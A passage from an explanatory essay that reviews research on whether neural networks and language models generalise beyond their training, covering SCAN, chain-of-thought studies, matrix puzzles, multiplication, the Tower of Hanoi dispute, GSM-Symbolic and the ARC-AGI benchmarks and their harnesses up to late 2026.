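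When Lake and Baroni trained networks on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the rest right. Training on only 4 percent still gave about 93 percent accuracy. They then removed from the training set every command that combined "jump" with another word. The networks still saw "jump" on its own many times, and "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations. On commands such as "jump twice", the best network was right 1.2 percent of the time.

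The networks scored 90.3 percent on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump". The difference is that the action of turning left also occurs in commands like "walk left", so the networks had been trained on longer sequences that included it. The jump action occurred only in answer to the bare word "jump". When Lake and Baroni compared a network's internal codes, "run" was close to "look" (a similarity of 0.73, where 1 is the maximum), but the nearest neighbour of "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. Elman's network had learned to treat "boy" like "girl" because the two words appeared in the same places. In Lake and Baroni's training data, "jump" appeared in different places from "walk", and the network had no other way to learn that they were the same sort of word.

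Accuracy rose gradually as more examples were added. With 8 combined "jump" commands in training, accuracy on the others was 38.3 percent, and with 32 it was 88.4 percent. A learner that had the rule "*x* twice means do *x*, then do *x* again" would not need any combined "jump" examples. The same problem appeared in English–French translation. A network whose training included 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight new sentences such as "you are not daxy", although it got all eight right with "tired" in place of "daxy".

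Lake and Baroni themselves wondered whether the test was too opaque for a learner with no evidence that jumping is the same kind of thing as walking, which a person would already know. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further and argued that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a later set of SCAN tests that avoided the difficulty Lake and Baroni raised by using new combinations of familiar words, such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better on these tests, but still not as well as they would have if they had learned the rules.

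### Practice at learning new words

Six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught 25 people a made-up language from 14 examples. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one, and "dax fep" three red circles. So "wif fep" should mean three green circles. Other words, such as "blicket", took two arguments, as in "wif blicket dax", which meant green, red, green.

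After the researchers dropped five people for inattention, the rest gave exactly the right answer 80.7 percent of the time, and 72.5 percent when the answer was longer than any in the examples. A common mistake was to give one circle per word, as if "fep" were a colour too. Requiring a general reasoner to apply such rules without fail would therefore set a standard that most people don't meet.

The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 tasks like the one above, each with its own randomly generated grammar. "Fep" might mean "three times" in one task and "blue" in the next, so the network could do well only by working out the meanings from each task's examples. They then froze the weights and gave it the human test, whose grammar it had never seen. When they sampled answers according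 to the network's probabilities, 82.4 percent were correct. When they took the most probable answer each time, the most systematic of ten trained networks got everything right.

The researchers put human-style mistakes into the training data at roughly the human rate, so the closeness of 82.4 to 80.7 is less remarkable, and the perfect score is better evidence of what such a network can do. On SCAN itself, similar training, in which word meanings kept changing, cut the same transformer design's error rate on the "jump" commands from 99.27 percent to 0.22 percent.

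A different training regime overcame that failure in 2023, without any added symbolic machinery. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding, from looking inside small networks, that variety in the data matters more than the network's design. In a related experiment, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans* found that practice on many tasks let a network handle pairings of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, the network also learned better when similar examples came in blocks.

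But the network needs the right kind of practice. The network that mastered "jump" failed all the SCAN commands that required longer action sequences than its training had covered. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when it makes a new task resemble the practice tasks, even though the new task's test items are unlike its examples. A critic can still defend premise 1 by applying it to unfamiliar kinds of language instead of unfamiliar commands. The critic would be right, but the revised premise is much weaker than the one SCAN originally seemed to support, because a system that had practised enough kinds might seldom meet a new one.

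### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the study that critics cited most against chains of thought in 2025, also tests new combinations. The researchers trained language models from scratch so that they would know exactly what was in the training data. The main experiments used short strings of letters and two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string before the answer.

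The models were 100 percent accurate on pairs of operations from the training data. One test held back a single pair, moving the first letter to the end twice. The correct chain for APPLE is PPLEA and then PLEAP. The models had been trained on both operations and on every other pair, but they got only 0.01 percent of the complete chains right. The intermediate strings were all correct, and the mistakes came in the last step.

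In another test, the models trained only on "alphabet, then rotation" and had to do "rotation, then alphabet". They gave the right answer every time, but always with the wrong intermediate string. The two operations produce CCYRN in either order, so a model that ignored the instruction and used the order it had practised would still get the right answer. This is good evidence that a model can reach a correct answer through steps that don't match the task.

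Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution, and that architecture and scale are not what governs it. They back this up with a theorem. If the loss on any one problem is at most B, then with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + a term that shrinks as the data grow

where Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem is correct but does little for the conclusion, because it gives an upper limit on the error and so cannot show that any model must fail. When the test consists entirely of a combination missing from training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, which is twice the largest error possible.

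The experiment is also hard for any learner that depends on variety, because two operations give only four pairs, and a model can learn three of them as separate procedures. Li and Webb's networks took a similar shortcut when their training had little variety. Liang and colleagues' model, which knew a wider range of string operations, did far better on combinations it had not practised. Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a tiny share of examples of the missing combination, 0.015 percent, was enough for a model to learn it quickly. The study therefore shows that writing out steps does not by itself make a network treat operations as reusable parts. It is much weaker evidence about models trained on thousands of operations in many different combinations.

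### Matrix puzzles with familiar and unfamiliar values

Picture puzzles make it easier to test new combinations separately from new values. In 2018 researchers at DeepMind generated over a million puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test. Each puzzle has a 3 × 3 grid with the last panel missing and eight candidates to fill it, so random guessing is right 12.5 percent of the time. A hidden rule governs some attribute of the shapes or lines. For example, their number might increase along each row.

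Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, varied what the training puzzles left out. To test interpolation, they trained on every other shade and size and tested on the ones in between. To test extrapolation, they trained on the lower half of the scale and tested on the upper half. In a blog post of the same title, Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that trains on dark objects and then has to deal with light ones. These are the percentages of correct answers for the best network, which they had designed to compare panels with one another:

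| What the test changed | New puzzles of the training kind | Changed puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Shades and sizes between the trained ones | 79.0 | 64.4 |
| Familiar rules in new pairs | 63.9 | 41.9 |
| Shades and sizes beyond the trained ones | 69.3 | 17.2 |
| Rules about the colour of shapes, when training had none | 59.1 | 12.5 |

The rows differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is within each row. The network's score fell 15 points on interpolation and 52 on extrapolation. This result fits Marcus's slogan more closely than any other from the period.

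Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network may have failed on out-of-range values because it didn't perceive them properly, much like Elman's cats that had never seen horizontal stripes, rather than because it couldn't reason about them. That can't explain the last row, where every shade was familiar but the network failed to apply a known rule to a new attribute. Training the network to name the rule as well as pick the answer raised its score on new pairs of rules from 41.9 to 56.3 percent, but its score on out-of-range values fell from 17.2 to 15.5 percent.

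Barrett and colleagues thought a human baseline would be misleading, since people take such tests without a million practice puzzles. In informal testing, people with a lot of experience of these tests scored above 80 percent, while newcomers often could not answer every question. The researchers were confident that someone who could apply a rule to the colour of lines could also apply it to the colour of shapes, but they thought people might be unsure how to extend some rules from colour to size.

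By 2020 the ordinary puzzles were no longer hard for neural networks. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) reached 98.0 percent on them, using a better training method and a design related to that of DeepMind's best network, which had scored 62.6 percent. The improvement shows that the earlier score was due more to the training methods of 2018 than to neural networks themselves, but it doesn't show how well a network handles values outside the range it was trained on. Chollet's ARC puzzles now test the same ability with a new rule in every task.

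### Longer problems: multiplication

SCAN also included a length test. Lake and Baroni trained networks on commands that took up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that took 24 to 48. The best network got 20.8 percent right. Some of its errors came from stopping too soon, because accuracy rose to 60.2 percent when the researchers forced it to write the right number of actions. The remaining errors came from a loss of accuracy as the sequences grew.

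Multiplication became the standard example for language models. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that the GPT-4 of the time got 59 percent of products of two three-digit numbers right. They then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering most sizes up to three digits by three. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it with the full working written out produced the same pattern. They also kept training long after the scores had levelled off, to see whether the network would suddenly generalise as Power and colleagues' small networks had. It had not done so after $50,000 worth of training on questions and answers alone.

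The models tended to get the first and last digits of an answer right even when the whole was wrong, which suggests they had learned shortcuts for those digits instead of the full procedure. In 347 × 628 = 217,916, for example, the final 6 depends only on 7 × 8, and the size of the answer depends mostly on the leading digits, but the middle digits depend on every digit of both numbers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed working that contained at least one mistake, so the models had probably reached many of those answers some other way.

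Dziri and colleagues argue that the problem is deeper than one bad habit, because errors compound. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and that after a mistake the work gets back on track with probability c at each later step. If s(n) is the chance of being right after n steps, then

s(n) = (1 − ε) × s(n − 1) + c × (1 − s(n − 1))

The first part is the chance of having been right and staying right, and the second is the chance of having been wrong and recovering. In the long run s(n) settles at c ÷ (c + ε). With an error rate of 1 percent per step, this gives:

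| Steps | No recovery | 4% chance of recovery per step | 20% chance of recovery per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 80% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 80% | 95% |

Dziri and colleagues assume that c is close to zero, since two mistakes in a multiplication rarely cancel out. If so, failure on long problems is practically certain. The assumption was reasonable for the models of 2023, which wrote each line once without revising it, but it is doubtful for a reasoning model that rereads its work and wrong for a system that runs its steps through a proof checker. The table also shows that a modest ability to notice mistakes improves performance on long problems more than a large improvement in accuracy per step does, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate from a model's error rate alone.

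The individual steps of Liang and colleagues' model got worse on longer inputs, which compounding does not explain. Part of the reason is how a transformer tracks position. It attaches a code to each place in the text, and if no training problem had a twelfth digit, the network has had no practice with digits in that place. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier research in which networks generalised strongly in arithmetic only when these position codes reflected the procedure. For example, a designer might give the units digits of both numbers the same code, so that the network can line them up however long the numbers are.

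Besides the position codes, the form of the written steps and the length of the practice problems also matter, as the experiments by Nadgir, Liang and their colleagues showed. By adjusting the written steps and position codes, researchers can often get a transformer to handle problems two or three times as long as its training examples. Nothing in these results suggests that it will handle problems of any length, the way a program does.

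For practical purposes the failure at multiplication has gone, because current models can write a line of code and have a computer run it.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a paper from Apple revived the debate about longer problems, this time by testing reasoning models on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a disk on a smaller one. With N disks the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

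Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this puzzle and three others to models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models solved the smaller towers, began to fail at seven or eight disks and solved none of the slightly larger ones. More surprisingly, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they solved none, although they were well below their output limit. They also failed at about the same size when the prompt included the procedure for solving the puzzle.

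Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he wrote largely with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, made three objections:

- A full list of moves takes about 10 tokens per move, so beyond 12 or 13 disks it would not fit in the 64,000 tokens allowed.
- In another puzzle, River Crossing, the larger cases had no solution. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With a boat for three, this is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the study had counted these cases as failures.
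- Asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The second objection is right, and Apple's revised paper drops those cases. The first applies only to the largest towers. An eight-disk solution needs about 2,550 tokens, a small fraction of the limit, yet Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen's fallback argument, that models stop early to avoid a long answer, may explain some short answers but not wrong moves.

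In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by keeping each answer short. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, continuing from where it had left off. It still ran into trouble in the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. But in solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It also had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, where the models in Apple's study had mostly failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

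Compounding errors may explain part of the "collapse". DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2 percent of the time with eight disks. If it aimed for the shortest solution, an error rate of 0.67 percent per move would produce that figure. The same rate would give 81 percent success with five disks and 0.1 percent with ten. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so even a small, steady error rate causes a sharp drop in success. But compounding cannot explain all of the collapse. Claude 3.7 sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, even though it had got past move 100 with 10, which would not happen if it applied a procedure consistently.

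Neither the Apple paper nor the replies report how well people handle 255 moves without touching the disks. Someone working on paper would probably make occasional mistakes, but would notice an illegal position and go back.

Both sides agree that these models could state the procedure and write it as a program, but could not reliably carry out the steps themselves. Shojaee and colleagues respond that programs for the puzzle are common on the internet, so writing one may be recall, and that a model unable to follow steps reliably can't be trusted to coordinate tools on harder problems. The second concern was reasonable in mid-2025, but it has not held up as a forecast, because models now write and run programs through long stretches of work.

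### Changed numbers and a few small kiwis

People would least expect changes in wording to cause trouble. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from a popular set of school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers a program could change. It then tested 25 models on 50 variants of each question.

Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the high end of the range of scores on the variants, which suggests that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested.

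The paper also makes much of how widely the scores varied between one set of 100 variants and another, by about 15 points for one small model. That is weaker evidence than it seems. A model with an 80 percent chance on every question would, by luck alone, score about 18 points higher on its best set out of 50 than on its worst. (The gap would be smaller if some questions were reliably easy and others reliably hard.)

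Adding conditions lowered scores further. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. If the price drops again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25 percent discount on bills over $10 reduces that to $18. People would find the last version harder too, so the decline alone is weak evidence that the models can't reason abstractly.

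The most quoted result came from adding an irrelevant clause to word problems. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and got 185. Accuracy fell by over 65 percent for the worst-affected model, and the stronger o1-preview also declined significantly. Showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause generally did not help.

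The Apple paper differs from Marcus's even-number experiment in one respect, although he told Hoffmann that it showed basically the same thing. Mirzadeh and colleagues deliberately kept the new numbers in about the same range as the old ones, so by Marcus's definition the changed-number questions lay inside the training space, where he had made no firm prediction. The kiwi questions, which include a fact that doesn't matter, fit his argument better because school problems seldom do this.

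Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they would not expect a pupil who really understood the mathematics to be thrown by a change of name, but they did not measure this. A child who has only seen exercises in which every number counts might well subtract the small kiwis, as some models did, and an adult might wonder why they were mentioned.

For the leading models of 2026, sensitivity to changed numbers is no longer a serious objection. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, and models reached its gold-medal standard in 2025, which they could not have done by relying on having seen the same problems before. Those results are weaker evidence that models can ignore irrelevant information, because olympiad problems rarely contain any. We can't infer from the 2024 scores how often a current model would be misled by a stray remark in, say, a long email about an order.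 Measuring that would require a new test that people also take.

### Does practice at abstract logic help with anything else?

These tests all measure how much a model's performance drops as problems become less like its training examples. Researchers can also measure how much training improves performance on unrelated problems. If networks learned only the surface features of their examples, that improvement should be close to zero.

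In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Cao, Tan and colleagues trained two open models with 8 billion parameters on three kinds of abstract puzzle that contained no knowledge about the world. Deduction meant finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, induction meant continuing a number sequence, and abduction meant working backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. They then tested the models on tasks in ordinary language, such as solving detective stories, choosing the likeliest explanation of an event and judging claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

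Scores on these tasks rose by up to 14.60 points. Training on deduction puzzles helped most on average and training on abduction puzzles helped least, and the order was the same for transfer from one kind of puzzle to the other two. Training on a mixture of all three kinds improved scores on the realistic tasks less than training on any one kind. The gains on realistic tasks are a counterexample to the idea that training helps only with cases that resemble the training examples.

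The skill that carried over may not have been logic, however. The models learned by imitating solutions that larger models had written, and Cao and colleagues did not remove the incorrect ones. One of the two teachers, Llama-3.3-70B, solved only 33 percent of the deduction puzzles in the test, so most of its deductions were probably wrong. Yet the models that copied this teacher had the best average results on the realistic tasks, which is hard to explain if they gained from learning valid inferences. It seems more likely that they picked up a way of working, such as listing the conditions and checking them one at a time, and applied it to things they already knew from reading. A useful control would be to train the same models on equally long and orderly solutions to puzzles that involve no logic.

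## Can they work out rules no one has given them? The ARC-AGI tests

In most of the tests described so far, the network had been trained on the rule or given it in the prompt. Chollet designed ARC for the harder case where the solver must discover the rule. His 2019 puzzle set is now called ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize, the foundation he helped start to run the tests, has added two more tests.

### A grid puzzle, step by step

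An ARC puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The solver then gets a new "before" grid and has to produce its "after". Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that no two puzzles have the same rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance.

Here is a made-up puzzle, smaller than most real ones. Each number stands for a colour, 0 is the black background, and slashes separate the rows.

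| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 5 |
| Second example | 2 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 4 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 2 4 0 |
| Test | 6 0 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 0 | ? |

A solver might go through these steps:

1. Compare the grids. Every coloured cell keeps its colour and its column, and only its height changes.
2. Propose a rule, such as "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". It fits both examples.
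3. Apply it to the test. The 6 and the 1 are in the same column, so they would land on the same spot and one of them would vanish.
4. Revise the rule so that cells fall until they reach the floor or another cell. This also fits both examples, and it gives 0 0 0 / 6 0 0 / 1 0 0.

The examples do not rule out a version in which the 1 erases the 6. People prefer the other answer because they expect solid objects to stack, which is part of the core knowledge that Chollet assumes everyone shares.

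### From grids to games

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept this format. According to Case and Danger, its designers removed puzzles that a computer could solve by brute force, tested puzzles on people to gauge difficulty, and usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle. In the made-up example, a cell that lands on another might also take that cell's colour. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, and the median attempt takes 2.3 minutes.

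ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. At each step the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells the player which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. The player has to work this out by trying things, without the ready-made examples that a grid puzzle provides.

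The score depends on how many actions the player uses. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level it took the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the median for that level. People who gave up on a level do not count towards its median, so the baseline is harder to match than a typical tester's performance.

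Later levels count for more, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes the weight as rising linearly with the level. If each level's weight equals its number, the first of six levels is worth 1/21 of the game's score, or about 5 percent. A system that works out the basic controls of every game and then gets stuck will therefore score close to zero.

### From zero to 100 percent

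Early language models did very badly on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). Specialised programs did better. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during that year's contest. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power.

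Over four years, ever larger models trained mainly to predict text gained five points, and then a reasoning model gained about seventy more within months. This supports the critics' view that more of the same training would not be enough, but it counts against the conclusion that neural networks were the obstacle.

ARC Prize's contests require programs that run offline on limited hardware. The best entry of 2025 got 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle. Commercial models were already well ahead. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75 percent on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). A year later the contest entries had caught up. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on the hidden part of the test, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline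 Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms. Three other teams passed 85 percent.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. These are the percentages that models scored on games that ARC Prize does not publish. The two columns differ in what the surrounding software let the model remember:

| 2026 | Model | Only the notes it chose to keep | Its reasoning kept too |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.51 | |
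| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | |

The December figures come from results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *ARC Prize 2026*. Tufa Labs won the offline contest on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent.

In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff identified causes of the spring's low scores by reviewing 160 replays of two models that had both scored under half a percent. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked. The models could also notice regularities but were bad at testing them, dropping some hypotheses that were right and keeping others that were wrong.

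### How the successful systems find a rule

The method that became dominant in 2025 makes this testing explicit. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's contest, calls it a *refinement loop*, which repeatedly improves a program for one task using feedback.

In the falling-cells example, a model might first write a program that moves each coloured cell down two rows. When a computer runs it on the first example, the 3 ends up in the right place, but the 5, which was already on the bottom row, drops off the grid. The model then uses this mismatch to revise the program so that cells stop at the bottom row. This loop can only catch errors that the examples expose, so it would accept a program in which one cell overwrites another. The system still has to judge which of the programs that fit the examples is the natural one.

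*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard. It runs several copies of an open language model, each of which writes and tests programs in its own workspace. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model tests its ideas with short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Its weights do not change during a game, so everything it learns is in the text and the files. Frieder found no single component that explained the result.

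A game also lets the system run an experiment when two rules fit equally well. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent in which the model has to attach a prediction to every batch of actions, so each batch is a test. Zeng and colleagues have the model write the whole mechanism of the game as a program, check it against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. They separate deciding what the objects and their properties are from finding how an action changes them. The model can't do the second if it gets the first wrong, because no rule about doors will work if it has mistaken the door for part of the wall.

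GPT-6 Astra did much of this without running a program, using a shorthand it devised for its notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that the player is carrying nothing. In another it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms, named by their colours, in a fixed order. Nothing outside the model checks these notes, so an error remains until the model detects it.

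ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setting where it could run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. It also wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

It is unclear how much of this apparatus a strong model needs. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse, according to ARC Prize's account of the contest's first round in June. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the game as an image.

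### What the two harnesses keep between moves

A model's *harness* is the software that passes it observations and stores its notes. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning. When the conversation gets long, the adapter uses *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter version.

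OpenAI had argued for such a change in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, as 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The model could still see its earlier moves, but not its reasoning for them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the early observations. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text.

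Astra's score depended on both the harness and the model, so the headline of Constantin's (2026) September story in The Next Web, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is half right. The adapter made a huge difference to Astra, but it contains no information about any game, and it did not do nearly as much for the earlier model, Sol. With much the same help, Sol scored 38.3 percent on public games that seem to be easier than the hidden ones. On ARC Prize's own harness, Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored 62.7 percent.

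ARC Prize's figures for different amounts of reasoning are more informative than the headline numbers. They are percentages for GPT-6 Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

How much the model reasoned before each move mattered a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, perhaps because the Standard harness made the model work out the game afresh each time. Oddly, a little reasoning was worse than none, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in visible notes, which are kept. In the bottom row, the adapter added over 60 points even though the model did no hidden reasoning and so should have had none to preserve. This suggests that keeping the rest of the conversation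 also helps a lot.

So Astra can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game if it keeps a full record, but it is much worse at deciding for itself what to write down. This is a real weakness, though people share it to some extent. But the human testers kept their train of thought between moves, so the adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness too. Chollet accepted in July that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but had no objection as long as the companies report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

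### Solving the puzzles without a large language model

A large language model draws on what it learned from its training text, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from reasoning about the puzzle. Some researchers avoid this problem by training small networks on ARC puzzles alone.

ARC Prize's 2025 paper award went to a paper on a network with 7 million parameters that scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde got almost the same results, 44 and 7 percent, with a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Vakde trained it from scratch on the practice puzzles and the example pairs from the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters had reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2026.

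About a thousand puzzles is very little data for deep learning, so these results are evidence against the idea that networks always need enormous numbers of examples. But Vakde also notes that every concept in the test puzzles appears somewhere in the practice puzzles. The test puzzles are new mainly in how they combine these concepts, and scores fell steeply on ARC-AGI-2, where the combinations are more complicated.

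Case and Danger took the opposite approach with AlexNot, which contains no neural network. It looks for the program that best compresses the examples, meaning a short one that leaves few errors to correct. For example, the rule "coloured cells fall" is shorter than a list of where every cell ended up, and it gives the same grids. AlexNot starts from simple programs, varies them, keeps the best and repeats. Hand-written pattern finders, which look for features such as movement and symmetry, guide the search.

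AlexNot got 13.33 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles. The third-placed entry in the 2025 contest got 12.6 percent, but on the hidden puzzles, so the scores are only roughly comparable. AlexNot was far cheaper, at about $0.000035 a puzzle compared with 20 cents. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural network that had won in 2025 with 24 percent, the combined system scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard. This suggests that the two fail on partly different puzzles.

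This result does not show that symbols alone are enough, and Case and Danger explicitly do not claim that it does. A human supplied the knowledge in their pattern finders, which Chollet's measure of intelligence would count against the system. AlexNot also scores far below 91 percent. It is useful as a baseline for judging other systems. A program that costs almost nothing and has no knowledge of the world can solve one in eight of these puzzles, so a score of that size is weak evidence of general reasoning.

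### Doubts about the scores

An obvious concern is that models may have practised on ARC puzzles. OpenAI trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. They are intended for that purpose, but the training made at least the format familiar. *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of ARC Prize's December 2025 analysis, reports more direct evidence: models referred to the correct ARC colours in their reasoning although nobody had told them which colours the numbers stood for. That knowledge most likely came from ARC material in their training data.

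A model that knows the colours still has to work out the rule for each hidden puzzle. These models are best described as inferring new rules within a familiar type of puzzle. Lake and Baroni's small transformer did something similar with made-up languages, after practising on 100,000 of them. ARC-AGI-3 was a new type in March, which is consistent with the near-zero scores at launch. By September, AI companies had had months to study its 25 public games and could have built thousands more like them. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did so for Astra. If it did, the jump from 7.8 percent is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a type of problem that nobody had prepared it for.

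Human-designed harnesses raise a similar question. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score depended enormously on what surrounded it:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and compaction | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's, with a prediction for each batch of actions | 85.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues', with the game written as a program | 95.35% |

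The last figure is somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues reran the games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Still, most of the improvement from 38 percent came from people telling the model how to investigate by predicting, testing and writing things down. Chollet would call those instructions a prior. In July it was reasonable to say that the human designers supplied the scientific method and the model filled in the details. That is much harder to say of Astra, which scored 99.9 percent with a harness that helped it remember but did not tell it how to experiment.

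Cost used to be a stronger objection than it is now. o3 needed 172 times as much computing to gain 12 more points, which looks like brute force. Astra's 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, which would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts by human testers at about $12.78 each. But the contest systems run on a handful of graphics cards, and Astra's run with the adapter cost less than half as much as the equivalent run without it. ARC-AGI-3 was built to measure efficiency in actions, and at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. However, the action count leaves out all the experience that went into training.

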